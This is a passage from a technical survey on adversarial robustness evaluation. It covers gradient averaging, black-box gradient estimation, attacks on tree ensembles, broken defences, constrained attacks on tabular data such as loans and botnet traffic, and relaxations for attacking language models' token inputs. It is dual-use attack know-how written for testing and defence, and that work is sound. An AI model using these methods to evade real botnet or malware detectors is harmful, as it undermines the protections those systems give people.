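A randomised system, for example one that resizes each image by a random amount, returns a different gradient on every call. The standard repair, Expectation over Transformation, maximises the average objective over the randomness $r$:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_r[J_r(x)] = \mathbb{E}_r[\nabla J_r(x)] \approx \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla J_{r_i}(x).$$

Each step takes $n$ gradients, and the random error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. If a pixel's true slope is 1 and one call has a standard error of 5, a sign step moves the pixel the wrong way 42% of the time. Averaging 100 calls reduces this to about 2%. The equality requires differentiable outputs, so it does not help with a hard decision such as $D$.

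Gradient ascent on the averaged objective searches for inputs that fail consistently, which is a stricter and usually more useful standard than a single failure. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence, based on a generative model, that misclassified even unaltered test images 5–10% of the time because of its own randomness. An attacker could resubmit the same image until the defence misclassified it.

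Averaging does not make up for a badly chosen objective either. Another defence that Tramèr and colleagues examined rejects images whose logits change unusually under random noise, and it reportedly detected 71.4% of attacks. Its designers had already tried attacking it by averaging the ordinary loss, with little success, because PGD on that loss produces suspiciously confident predictions. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the logits match those of a real image from another class. This reduced detection to 17%, and averaging that objective over the noise reduced it to zero.

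Some systems with no randomness also require averaging the gradient. The k-Winners-Take-All defence keeps only the $k$ largest outputs of each layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change in the input can change which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps between many short pieces, and the slope on one piece does not show how the loss changes on the next. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps, or two million gradients per image. Their attack reduced accuracy from a reported 13.1% to zero and, for a version with adversarial training (training on attacked images), from 50.0% to 0.16%. The defence had made adversarial training worse because the attacks used in training also failed.

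### Systems that return only outputs

If a system returns scores but no gradients, a tester can estimate each slope from two queries:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{J(x + h e_i) - J(x - h e_i)}{2h},$$

where $e_i$ changes only coordinate $i$. One gradient takes 1,568 queries for a 28-by-28 image and 301,056 for a 224-by-224 colour image. Twenty steps on the latter would take about six million.

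The distance $h$ has to be small enough not to blur curvature but large enough that rounding doesn't hide the change in the score. If the slope is 0.3 and the system reports two decimals, moving by 0.001 each way changes the score by 0.0006, which usually doesn't show. Moving by 0.05 each way changes it by 0.03, which is large enough to show. Tramèr and colleagues use finely rounded logits as an example where true gradients are zero and finite differences still work.

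Random directions need fewer queries per step. Draw a vector $u$ of independent standard normal numbers and compute

$$\frac{J(x+\sigma u) - J(x-\sigma u)}{2\sigma}\,u,$$

then average over $n$ draws. This estimates the gradient of the Gaussian-smoothed objective without bias, so it has the same blind spots as smoothing. Where $J$ is nearly linear, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient in $d$ dimensions is roughly $1/\sqrt{1+(d+1)/n}$. For 784 pixels and 50 draws this is about 0.25. A short step then gains a quarter as much as a step along the true gradient, for 100 queries instead of 1,568.

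Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Adversarial Sample Generation Based on Differential Evolution*, estimate only the signs of the gradient. They keep a population of patterns, each with $+1$ or $-1$ for every pixel. To make a new pattern, they copy one parent's signs and may flip them where two other patterns differ. They mix the new pattern with an existing one, apply the mixture to the image, and keep it if it reduces the correct class's lead more than the existing pattern does. The best pattern then serves as a sign step. They report success on every untargeted attack and over 95% of targeted ones, in under half a minute per image.

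### Decision trees

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether $x_3$ is above 0.7, and returns the value stored at the leaf it reaches. Its output is constant within each leaf, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. An ensemble adds up the values of many trees, so its output has more and smaller steps but is still constant between them. Every such model would therefore appear robust under PGA.

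Exact search is easy for a single tree. Each leaf covers a box, so the search takes the highest value among the leaves whose boxes overlap the permitted box. In an ensemble, the leaves of different trees overlap. If 20 features each have five thresholds within the permitted range, the thresholds divide the permitted box into $6^{20}$ cells, or about $3.7\times10^{15}$. A mixed-integer program uses yes/no variables for the thresholds and leaves, selects one leaf per tree, and maximises the total of their values. The solver can rule out large groups of cells by bounding the highest total they could contain.

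*Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) recommends exact search particularly for models with discrete or piecewise-linear structure. As with neural networks, the solver determines whether a failure exists if it runs to completion, but this can take a lot of computing time.

Evolutionary search scales more easily but provides no proof. It can work on an ensemble because it makes larger jumps and compares total scores, which differ between cells. Suppose a model adds 0.6 to its score if $x_1 > 0.5$ and another 0.6 if $x_2 > 0.5$, and fails when the total exceeds 1. Starting from $(0.4, 0.4)$, a jump that crosses only the first threshold raises the score to 0.6, and selection keeps the new point. If the model returns only a label, both points get the same label, so selection has no basis for preferring the new one.

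Lin, Xu and colleagues mention a method by Cheng and others that uses only labels and also applies to decision trees. It measures how far an input can move in a given direction before the label changes. This distance usually varies gradually with the direction, even though the label changes abruptly, so the search can optimize the distance.

### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences against adversarial examples accepted at ICLR 2018. All nine were presented as able to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on what the paper called obfuscated gradients. Some of these had shattered gradients, caused by non-differentiable steps or unstable arithmetic. Others used randomness, or ran long internal loops that made gradients vanish or explode.

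The attacks used the backward-pass substitution and the averaging described above. For internal loops, they searched over a different variable $z$, with $x = h(z)$ chosen so that the loop leaves $h(z)$ unchanged and the attack need not differentiate through it. (The same difficulty arises in simulators and networked systems when the objective contains an optimiser's result.) The attacks broke six defences completely, reducing their accuracies to between 0% and 9% without any added adversarial training, and reduced the seventh's to 55%. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training and kept accuracies of 47% and 15% at their respective budgets.

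Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs of a broken search.

| Observation | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A single-step attack beats an iterative one | The iterative attack could take that step and then improve on it |
| An attack without gradients beats one with them | The attack with gradients has more information |
| An unlimited budget doesn't give 100% success | The attack could replace the image entirely |
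| Random sampling finds failures that the gradient attack misses | A working search should find failures that common |
| A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate | Every input allowed before is still allowed |

Passing these checks doesn't establish robustness. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences, even though almost all of them had been tested against attacks adapted to them. The noise-based detector described above had shown no clear warning signs, partly because its evaluation included so few figures.

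A working search can also be slow. Lee and Chandrakasan trained a network with excessive weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The network kept 7.11% accuracy after five PGD iterations, compared with 0.12% for a network without the penalty, but less than 0.1% after 100 iterations. Durgule recommends recording the step at which each input first fails, because this separated robust from fragile networks when their average loss curves looked alike. But as the weight-decay example shows, late failure can also reflect a slow search, so the attack has to run until extra steps produce no new failures.

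### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

Recent work shows the same pattern in networks that have no special components for hiding gradients. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers with reinforcement learning. The network guesses a label, sometimes at random, and receives a reward of 1 if the guess is right. These classifiers were almost as accurate as ordinary ones on normal images, and much more accurate under PGD.

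The table gives accuracy in per cent for a six-layer network on CIFAR-10. APGD-CE is Auto-PGD with a cross-entropy loss, and Square changes random square patches without using gradients.

| Attack | Ordinary | Ordinary + adversarial training | Reinforcement | Reinforcement + adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.74 | 90.11 | 88.50 | 87.63 |
| PGD | 5.00 | 4.96 | 55.77 | 48.63 |
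| Images made by attacking the ordinary network | 5.81 | 9.53 | 8.29 | 30.88 |
| APGD-CE | 15.42 | 24.87 | 16.71 | 36.27 |
| Square | 11.6 | 19.55 | 11.96 | 32.41 |

With reinforcement learning alone, nearly all the apparent robustness was illusory. Images made by attacking the ordinary network reduced accuracy to 8.29%, so PGD had missed many failures. The PGD budget was also very large, a Euclidean change of 7, equivalent to changing every colour value by about 32/255. When an attack with that much freedom fails on half the images, that alone is reason to suspect the attack.

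Zou and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between successive gradients during the attack. It was about 0.8 for the ordinary network, so the steps kept to roughly the same direction. For the reinforcement-trained network it was about $-0.2$, so successive steps partly undid each other. This unstable direction is a more convincing explanation than the second cause they give, the network's smaller gradients, because the attack rescales every gradient to the same length before taking a step. Averaging gradients over nearby inputs, as in the attack on k-Winners-Take-All, would test this explanation directly.

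Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training gave a more durable gain. Accuracy under Square was 32.41%, compared with 19.55% for adversarial training alone, and Square doesn't use gradients, so the training could not have weakened the attack by spoiling them. The 48.63% accuracy under PGD still overstated robustness, because accuracy was only 22.56% on images made by attacking the adversarially trained ordinary network. That was about four times the ordinary network's own accuracy on the same images, 5.74%.

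## Tabular records, network traffic and software

An image classifier receives the pixels themselves, but a loan model never receives a loan. Software first turns the application into a list of numbers, such as the amount, the monthly payment and a yes/no entry for each possible purpose. This step is the feature map, written $\varphi$, and the list it produces from an object $z$ is the feature vector $\varphi(z)$. The sample space is the set of vectors that the map can produce from real objects:

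$$S = \{\varphi(z) : z \text{ is a real object}\}.$$

PGA searches over vectors and can easily leave $S$. The tester then has a vector that the model gets wrong, but no loan, network connection or program that would produce it.

Nobody can list $S$ in full, so testers write down rules that every real record satisfies. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani et al., 2025) reviews 53 studies and distinguishes three kinds of rule. Mutability rules hold constant the features that an attacker can't change, such as date of birth. Structural rules give each feature a type and a range, such as a whole number between 0 and 120 for age. Dependencies link features. For example, total debt must equal mortgage debt plus credit card debt.

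Dependencies between features cause most of the difficulty in producing valid inputs, while rules about single features are easy to enforce by clipping, rounding or picking a listed category. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that corrects each edit in this way and uses only predicted labels. It reports success rates above 90%.

A small change to a record is also less certain to leave the right answer unchanged. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose status changes from employed to unemployed. Only one feature has changed, but a lender would be right to reconsider the loan.

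### Why loan records do not form a convex set

The Lending Club data, a public set of loan records, contains loans over 36 or 60 months. The monthly payment $I$ follows from the amount $L$, the monthly interest rate $R$ and the number of months $T$:

$$I = \frac{L\,R\,(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1}.$$

The set of valid loan records isn't convex. A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month costs about 332 a month over 36 months and about 222 over 60. The midpoint of these two records has a term of 48 months and a payment of about 277. It is invalid both because the lender offers no 48-month loan and because the payment formula gives about 263 for that term.

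The term rule is the main reason the valid records here do not form a convex set. With the term fixed at 36 months, the valid records form a surface that curves only slightly. Averaging a loan at 1% with one at 1.2% gives a payment within about three cents of the correct one. This error still violates the exact payment equation, so some step has to correct the payment.

Much of the trouble comes from treating the payment as a separate coordinate, when the amount, rate and term determine it. A tester can instead fix the term, search over the amount and rate, and compute the payment from all three. For each term, the limits on amount and rate form a box, and the chain rule carries the gradient through the payment formula. The tester runs one search per term and keeps the worst result. Every candidate is valid by construction, as in the search inside a decoder described earlier.

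The change of coordinates has two drawbacks. A limit on how far the payment may change becomes a curved limit on the amount and the rate, so clipping no longer gives the exact projection. Each categorical feature also multiplies the number of separate searches by its number of options, so ten features with five options each would need 9,765,625 searches.

### When no real object matches the vector

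A loan officer could probably write out a loan with any valid combination of amount, rate and term, but software is harder to construct from its features. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) discusses the inverse feature-mapping problem, which is how to find a real object with a given feature vector. Several programs can share one vector, and many vectors match no program. If the feature map is differentiable, the gradient can pass through it to the object, but for software the map is usually neither differentiable nor invertible, so a tester has to edit the program and recompute its features.

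An edit rarely changes only the intended features. Suppose a classifier counts a program's functions and imported libraries. Adding one function may require a new library, which changes the second count too. If PGA returned the change $\delta^\ast$, the edited program has the features

$$\varphi(z') = x + \delta^\ast + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ contains what Pierazzi and colleagues call the side-effect features. These can cancel the intended effect. If the new function lowers a linear classifier's score by 0.8 and the library raises it by 0.9, the edit as a whole moves the score the wrong way.

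Pierazzi and colleagues compare the side effects $\eta$ with the move that projection makes when it returns a point to the feasible set. The comparison is loose because projection picks the nearest feasible point, whereas side effects depend on how the object is built and can be large. The same edit can have different side effects in two programs, and the tester usually can't calculate them in advance.

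The edited object also has to meet four kinds of constraint.

| Constraint | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The tester can make the edit automatically | Code may be added but not removed |
| Preserved semantics | The object still does what it did before | The program gives the same outputs on a set of tests |
| Plausibility | A person inspecting the object would accept it | Source code looks as if a person wrote it |
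| Robustness to preprocessing | The edit survives any clean-up before classification | The clean-up removes unused code |

Only some of these constraints translate into rules about features, so the set of vectors that satisfy the rules is usually larger than $S$. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real object can fool the classifier only if some vector that satisfies the rules also does. The converse holds if, for every feature change the rules allow, some acceptable edit produces exactly that change. This condition is nearly met for image pixels but not for programs.

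Feature rules are therefore better suited to proving safety than to demonstrating failure. If a verifier shows that no rule-abiding vector within the budget fools the model, then no real object within that budget does. When PGA finds a rule-abiding vector that fools the model, the failure isn't demonstrated until someone produces a real object with those features.

### Turning rules into penalties

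*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi et al., 2021) extends PGD to records whose features depend on one another. Its attack, constrained PGD (CPGD), turns each rule relating the features into a penalty that is zero when the record obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation.

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| $a = b$ | $\lvert a - b\rvert$ |
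| $a \le b$ | $\max(0,\ a - b)$ |
| Both of two rules | The sum of their penalties |
| Either of two rules | The smaller of their penalties |

The loan with a 48-month term and a payment of 277 would have a penalty of 12 for the term and about 14 for the payment, before any scaling of the features. CPGD subtracts the penalties from the model's loss $\ell$ and ascends the result:

$$J(x) = \ell(x) - \sum_i \mathrm{penalty}_i(x), \qquad x_{t+1} = P\Big(R\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla J(x_t))\big)\Big).$$

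$P$ projects onto the set allowed by the limit on change, and the repair operator $R$ edits the record so that it obeys some of the rules. In the 2021 version, the gradient includes only the convex penalties, and $R$ handles the other rules.

One weakness of using penalties instead of projection is that they can stop a gradient search from moving between valid values. The penalty for "36 or 60 months" is $\min(|T-36|, |T-60|)$, which rises as the term $T$ goes from 36 to 48. A search that starts at 36 cannot get past 48 unless the loss rises faster than the penalty over that range.

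Another problem is that the loss can outweigh the penalties, because their weight is fixed. Suppose the rule is $x \le 1$ and the loss rises by 2 for each unit of $x$. The penalty subtracts only 1 per unit, so the search keeps moving away from the valid records. The penalty for an equation such as $a = b$ has a kink where the rule holds, and steps of fixed length cross from one side to the other without landing on it.

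The repair operator is mainly for such equations. A later version, which Simonetto and two colleagues published in 2024, looks for equations with a single feature on the left and sets that feature to the value of the right-hand side. If a step raises the 36-month loan from 10,000 to 10,500, the operator sets the payment to about 349.

Overwriting a feature can undo progress that projection would keep. If the rule is $x_1 = x_2$, the loss is $\ell = x_1$ and the search starts at $(0, 0)$, a step of 0.1 leads to $(0.1, 0)$. Projection then gives $(0.05, 0.05)$, and further steps keep increasing the loss. The repair operator instead replaces $x_1$ with the value of $x_2$, which returns the search to $(0, 0)$ every time. The penalty doesn't help, because software returns a slope of zero for $|x_1 - x_2|$ at the starting point. Substituting $x_2$ for $x_1$ in the loss would solve the problem,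 just as computing the payment from the amount and the rate does for loans.

### Gradient search against evolution

Simonetto and colleagues compared CPGD with MOEVA, an evolutionary search that uses the same penalties but no gradients. MOEVA starts with many copies of the original record, which satisfies every rule. In each generation it mixes the feature values of pairs of records and mutates some of them. The mutations follow the rules about single features. MOEVA then scores every record on the model's probability for the true class, the distance from the original and the total penalty, and gives priority to records that no other record beats on all three.

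The 2021 tests used two neural networks. One classified loans, and the attacks started from 4,000 loans in its high-risk class. The other was used to detect traffic from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, and the attacks started from 389 botnet records. An attacker could change 432 of the 756 features in each traffic record. The table gives the percentage of original records for which each attack found a valid record, a misclassified one, and one that was both.

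| Data | Attack | Valid | Misclassified | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | PGD | 0.00 | 22.20 | 0.00 |
| Loans | PGD, then a solver | 2.43 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Loans | CPGD | 61.68 | 22.03 | 9.85 |
| Loans | MOEVA | 100.00 | 99.90 | 97.48 |
| Botnet | PGD | 0.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| Botnet | PGD, then a solver | 100.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Botnet | CPGD | 0.00 | 17.57 | 0.00 |
| Botnet | MOEVA | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

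Plain PGD fooled the botnet network every time, but none of its outputs were valid records. For every botnet record, the solver, Gurobi, then found a valid record close to PGD's output and within the budget. The network classified all of these valid records correctly, so PGD's success had depended on impossible combinations of values.

The solver ran only once, after the search had finished. The tests did not include PGA with a projection after every step, so the results are little evidence of how that method would perform.

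The gap between 36- and 60-month terms can't explain why CPGD failed on 90% of the loans, because the perturbation budget didn't allow it to change the term. Simonetto and colleagues scaled each feature to run from 0 to 1 and allowed a Euclidean change of 0.2, but changing the term or switching a yes/no feature requires a change of at least 1. Doubling the iterations from 1,000 to 2,000 made little difference, raising the success rate only from 9.85% to 10.75%.

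MOEVA's success took a lot of computation. On the botnet data it succeeded for 12.92% of records after 100 generations, 99.48% after 500 and all of them after 1,000.

### Longer steps and more starting points

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy suspected in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) that poor tuning had weakened the gradient attack. Their new version, CAPGD, begins with a step twice the size of the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the objective, or if the best value has stopped improving. It adds momentum, which carries part of the previous move into the next one, and it repairs the record at every iteration. It runs twice, once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget.

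The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first, then MOEVA on the records for which CAPGD found no valid adversarial example. The tests used five neural network designs for tabular data and covered loans, phishing web addresses, intensive-care patients and botnet traffic. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent for some of these tests, counting any invalid output as a failed attack. The last three columns give running times in seconds.

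| Data and network | Clean | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA | CAPGD time | MOEVA time | CAA time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1 | 50 | 10 |
| Loans, VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 | 1 | 49 | 13 |
| Loans, TabTransformer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 | 5 | 124 | 83 |
| Loans, STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 | 3 | 60 | 57 |
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6 | 91.9 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 8.9 | 1 | 75 | 17 |
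| Patients, TabNet | 79.7 | 76.0 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 | 5 | 77 | 25 |
| Botnet, VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 | 40.8 | 4 | 107 | 116 |
| Botnet, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7 | 157 | 182 |

CPGD found no adversarial examples for the loan network RLN, while CAPGD reduced the network's robust accuracy from 68.3% to 0.2%. Both attacks were subject to the same loan rules, so the rules alone do not explain CPGD's failure.

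The old attack was unlikely to do well in this comparison, though, because it ran for only ten iterations. Its schedule starts with a step of a tenth of the budget and, in a run this short, divides the step by ten at each iteration. If each gradient has unit length, the ten steps together cover about 11% of the permitted distance. In a run of 1,000 iterations, like those of 2021, the same schedule would keep the first step length for 142 iterations.

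Simonetto and colleagues also removed CAPGD's components one at a time. The RLN loan network's robust accuracy still fell to 1.1% without the adaptive step, and to 5.3% without repair at each iteration. So adaptation accounts for little of the improvement on that network, and the longer initial step may matter more. But removing adaptation raised TabNet's robust accuracy on the patient data from 10.2% to 42.3%. Repair mattered only on the loan data, where removing it raised TabNet's robust accuracy from 6.3% to 30.4%.

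CAPGD is much faster than MOEVA because it takes only ten gradient steps from each of two starting points, while MOEVA evaluates about 10,000 new records for each original. Each attack also succeeds on some records where the other fails. When Simonetto and colleagues compared them with a third attack, CAPGD was the only one of the three to succeed on 477 original records, and MOEVA was the only one to succeed on 953. CAA was up to five times as fast as MOEVA because its quick gradient search had already succeeded on the easy records. On the botnet data, where the gradient search found nothing, CAA was slightly slower than MOEVA.

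Running an evolutionary search for longer can weaken an attack. On the loan version of TabTransformer, robust accuracy under CAA rose from 7.9% to 10.5% when MOEVA ran for 1,000 generations instead of 100. Simonetto and colleagues think that later generations discarded valid failures while trading off the three measures. Saving each valid failure when it first appears would prevent this.

### Why botnet traffic stopped the gradient search

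No gradient attack moved any of the five botnet networks. The failures existed, since MOEVA found one for every record that TabNet classified correctly.

The rules themselves are not a convincing case of non-convexity. The 2021 paper counts 326 of the 360 botnet rules as linear and 34 as non-linear. The 34 rules limit the number of bytes per packet to 1,500. As long as the packet count is positive,

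$$\frac{\text{bytes}}{\text{packets}} \le 1500 \quad\text{means the same as}\quad \text{bytes} \le 1500 \times \text{packets},$$

which is linear. If the counts could take fractional values, all 360 rules together would define a convex set.

Simonetto and colleagues reran CAPGD, enforcing only some of the rules. The table gives the robust accuracy, in per cent, of the three networks that MOEVA could fool.

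| Rules in force | RLN | TabNet | VIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 360 | 97.8 | 96.1 | 95.1 |
| One equation for packets sent | 97.8 | 96.1 | 95.1 |
| 34 limits on bytes per packet | 75.3 | 31.4 | 0.0 |
| 324 comparisons of the form $a \le b$ | 97.2 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| A random tenth of those comparisons | 85.2 | 43.0 | 11.3 |

When the packet-size limits were the only rules enforced, CAPGD fooled VIME on every record. Following VIME's gradients therefore does lead to failures, and something about the other rules hinders the attack.

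CAPGD failed completely because of one linear equation, which involves 90 features and requires two sums of packet counts to be equal. The points that satisfy it form a hyperplane, and projection onto a hyperplane has a formula. If all 90 features use the same scale, projection changes each by one ninetieth of the difference between the sums. CAPGD doesn't compute this projection. Its repair operator handles only equations with a single feature on the left, and this one has a sum on each side. CAPGD therefore relies on its penalty, which almost never makes two sums exactly equal.

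The equation is even harder to satisfy when the counts must be whole numbers. An attack might make the sums match and then round each of the 90 counts separately. If the rounding errors are independent and uniform, their total has a standard deviation of about 2.7, and the sums still match only about 15% of the time. This is easier to overcome than the yes/no feature that undid every short step, because a correct method could round the counts and then adjust a few of them by one until the sums agree.

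The 324 comparisons also stop the search, because a record is valid only if it obeys all of them. If each rule held independently with a probability of 99%, all 324 would hold only about 4% of the time. Real records probably also start on the boundary of many rules. For example, when a port has a single connection, the minimum, maximum and sum of its traffic are equal, so even a tiny step that raises the minimum and lowers the maximum breaks a rule.

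Simonetto and colleagues offered a related explanation in 2021. Each rule adds a term to the objective, and the gradients of hundreds of terms can point in different or opposite directions. This fits the finding that the attack weakens steadily as the number of comparisons grows, but it doesn't explain how a single equation can stop the attack. The missing projection is a better explanation for that.

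A direct test would solve a quadratic program after every gradient step, as described earlier for linear inequalities, and then restore whole numbers. With 432 changeable features and 360 rules, each program would be small. An earlier attack by Chernikova and Oprea, which Simonetto and colleagues describe, offers some evidence that gradients can work on such data. Built specifically for network traffic, it changes the feature with the steepest gradient together with its related features, then corrects them until the record is feasible. It produced feasible adversarial records, but its design doesn't transfer easily to other data.

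The rules account for less of the robustness of the STG and TabTransformer botnet networks. When only the packet-size limits were enforced, CAPGD and MOEVA together left STG with 95.3% robust accuracy and TabTransformer with 94.3%, almost the same as on unaltered records. The networks may be robust within the budget, or both searches may have missed inputs that they misclassify.

### Extra rules as a defence

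A defender might hinder attacks further by adding more rules. The 2021 paper tried this by adding yes/no features, each computed from a pair of important features. Each new feature is 1 when exactly one member of the pair is at or above its average, and a new, deliberately non-convex rule requires it to stay consistent with the pair. On loans, CPGD's success rate fell from 9.85% to zero and MOEVA's from 97.48% to 80.43%. On the botnet network, MOEVA's success rate fell from 100% to zero.

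These figures may overstate the protection. When someone changes a real record, the feature map recomputes the added features, which keeps them consistent with the record. MOEVA apparently treated them as separate numbers and had to find consistent values by mutation. Part of the improvement could still be real, because the network also learned from the added features. Testing with an attack that recomputes these features after each edit would measure how much, just as repaired gradients exposed weak image defences.

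### Foundation models, diffusion and mined rules

A tabular foundation model is a large neural network pretrained on synthetic tables. It reads labelled records together with a new one and predicts the new record's label without further training. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) ran the same attacks on two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL. On the loan data, CAPGD reduced TabPFNv2's accuracy from 59.7% to 22.4%, and CAA reduced it to 9.0%. TabICL's accuracy fell from 59.6% to 18.5% under CAPGD and 10.2% under CAA. The study left out the botnet data because it has more than 500 features, the most these models accept.

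TabICL's results on phishing addresses show why a gradient attack needs an independent check. The model's accuracy was 96.7% on unaltered records and 82.9% under the gradient attack CAPGD. CAA, which includes an evolutionary stage, reduced it to 20.2%, and records that Djilani and colleagues had made by attacking a different network, RLN, reduced it to 17.5%. CAPGD had therefore missed most of TabICL's failures, even though it had direct access to the model.

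Other researchers have looked for better ways to return a record to the valid set. Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories*, use a diffusion model, which learns to turn noisy records into realistic ones. Their method, CARDIFF, writes each rule as an equation $c_r(x) = 0$ and measures the total violation as

$$\Phi(x) = \sum_r c_r(x)^2.$$

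It alternates PGD steps with refinement steps. Each refinement step moves the record towards the diffusion model's estimate of a clean record, then in a direction that decreases $\Phi$. The results on loan data with six rules were as follows.

| Attack | Robust accuracy (%) | Violation $\Phi$ |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.6 | 29.9 |
| CPGD | 51.4 | 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8 | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8 | 1.8 |

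CARDIFF's outputs come much closer to satisfying the constraints, but they would still need a final repair because a record is valid only when $\Phi$ is zero. The accuracies probably include invalid records, since plain PGD produced no valid loans in the 2021 tests. Fixed penalties too weak to offset the gain in loss would explain CAPGD's large violation, although a few extreme records could also dominate a sum of squares.

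CARDIFF also needs smooth rules. The two valid loan terms can be written as the smooth equation $(T-36)(T-60) = 0$, but the square of the left-hand side has zero slope at 48 months, halfway between them, so the gradient of the violation gives no direction there.

CaFA, an attack by Ben-Tov and others, uses the data to learn denial constraints, which are rules that forbid certain combinations of values. For example, a 36-month loan can't have a monthly payment below one thirty-sixth of the amount. According to Djilani and colleagues, CaFA first runs a version of PGD adapted to tabular data and then projects the result onto these constraints. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses CaFA for its tests on tabular data because the attack ensures valid inputs.

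Mining rules from data saves a tester from writing them by hand, but a pattern can hold in the sample by accident, and a rule based on it can exclude records that are possible. Mining can also miss real rules, which lets impossible records through. Djilani and colleagues decided against using CaFA on their datasets because its mining program, FastADC, can't handle the large number of constraints.

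How a tester scores invalid records can affect an attack's measured success as much as how the attack avoids them. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, used black-box methods to attack an ensemble of decision trees that classifies network traffic. One unrestricted attack changed the prediction for 81.8% of 1,000 records, but it put values as high as 247,739 into features that can only be 0 or 1. A version that rounded the results and kept one category per feature changed the prediction for 42.9%.

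Their tool, AURORA, gives less credit for a changed prediction when the record lies implausibly far from the original. This lowered the unrestricted attack's figure from 81.8% to 0.12% and left the other attack's at 42.9%. The 0.12% is a weighted score, not a share of valid records. The unrestricted attack's typical distance was about 36 times the plausible limit, where each changed prediction has a weight of about 0.0014.

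AURORA also gives each model a robustness score out of 100. In the worst case, this score is based on the most effective attack for each goal. This model scored 73, which AURORA labels "robust", with the unrestricted attacks, but 13 with attacks that respected the feature types.

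## Text, graphs and other discrete inputs

A sentence has no numerical part, unlike a loan record, which mixes numbers with categories. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its embedding, a list of up to several thousand numbers learned in training. The computation after that step is differentiable, but a tester can only choose tokens, and there is no text between "good" and "great" at which to measure a slope.

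One-hot vectors make the problem easier to write down. If the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, each token becomes a list of $V$ numbers with a 1 in its own place and 0 everywhere else. A text of $n$ tokens is then a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows, and multiplying it by the table of embeddings $E$ gives the network's input, $XE$. Real texts only produce zeros and ones in $X$, but the product $XE$ also makes sense for fractions. Once we allow fractions, the objective has a gradient:

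$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial X_{iv}} = \langle E_v,\ g_i\rangle,$$

where $E_v$ is the embedding of token $v$ and $g_i$ is the gradient of $J$ with respect to the embedding at position $i$. One backward pass gives this number for every token at every position. It is the rate at which $J$ changes as a little of token $v$ enters the mixture at position $i$. Since no text contains a little of a token, the gradient belongs to a relaxation of the problem, and every method below needs some way back to real text.

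### Free vectors and the nearest token

The simplest relaxation moves each token's embedding as an ordinary vector, without restricting it to the vocabulary, then replaces it with the nearest token's embedding, either after every step or only at the end.

A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to show what can go wrong. Let their embeddings be $a = (0,0)$, $b = (1,0)$ and $c = (0,1)$, and let the input be a single token with the objective

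$$J(e) = -10(e_1 + e_2 - 0.7)^2 - 0.1(e_1 - e_2 - 0.1)^2.$$

A search not restricted to tokens reaches the maximum at $(0.4, 0.3)$, where $J = 0$. The nearest token is $a$, at a distance of 0.5, while $b$ and $c$ are 0.67 and 0.81 away. But $a$ scores about $-4.90$, the worst of the three, and $b$ scores about $-0.98$. The objective falls steeply when the sum of the coordinates changes and barely at all when their difference changes. Euclidean distance weights both directions equally, so the projection picks $a$, even though $a$ differs from the maximum mainly in the sum.

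Projecting after every step makes the result depend on the step size. The gradient of $J$ changes at a rate of at most $L = 40$, so the step size from the usual theorem is $1/L = 0.025$. With that step size, the projection returns every token to itself, so a search that starts at $a$ stays there. With 0.05, the search moves from $a$ to $b$, the best token, and stops. With 0.1, it alternates between $a$ and $b$ forever.

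*K-PGD*, a paper on speeding up this kind of search, gives a convergence theorem that covers discrete sets. The theorem only bounds the distance the search moves between iterations, so, like the earlier theorems for such sets, it doesn't rule out a search that never leaves $a$.

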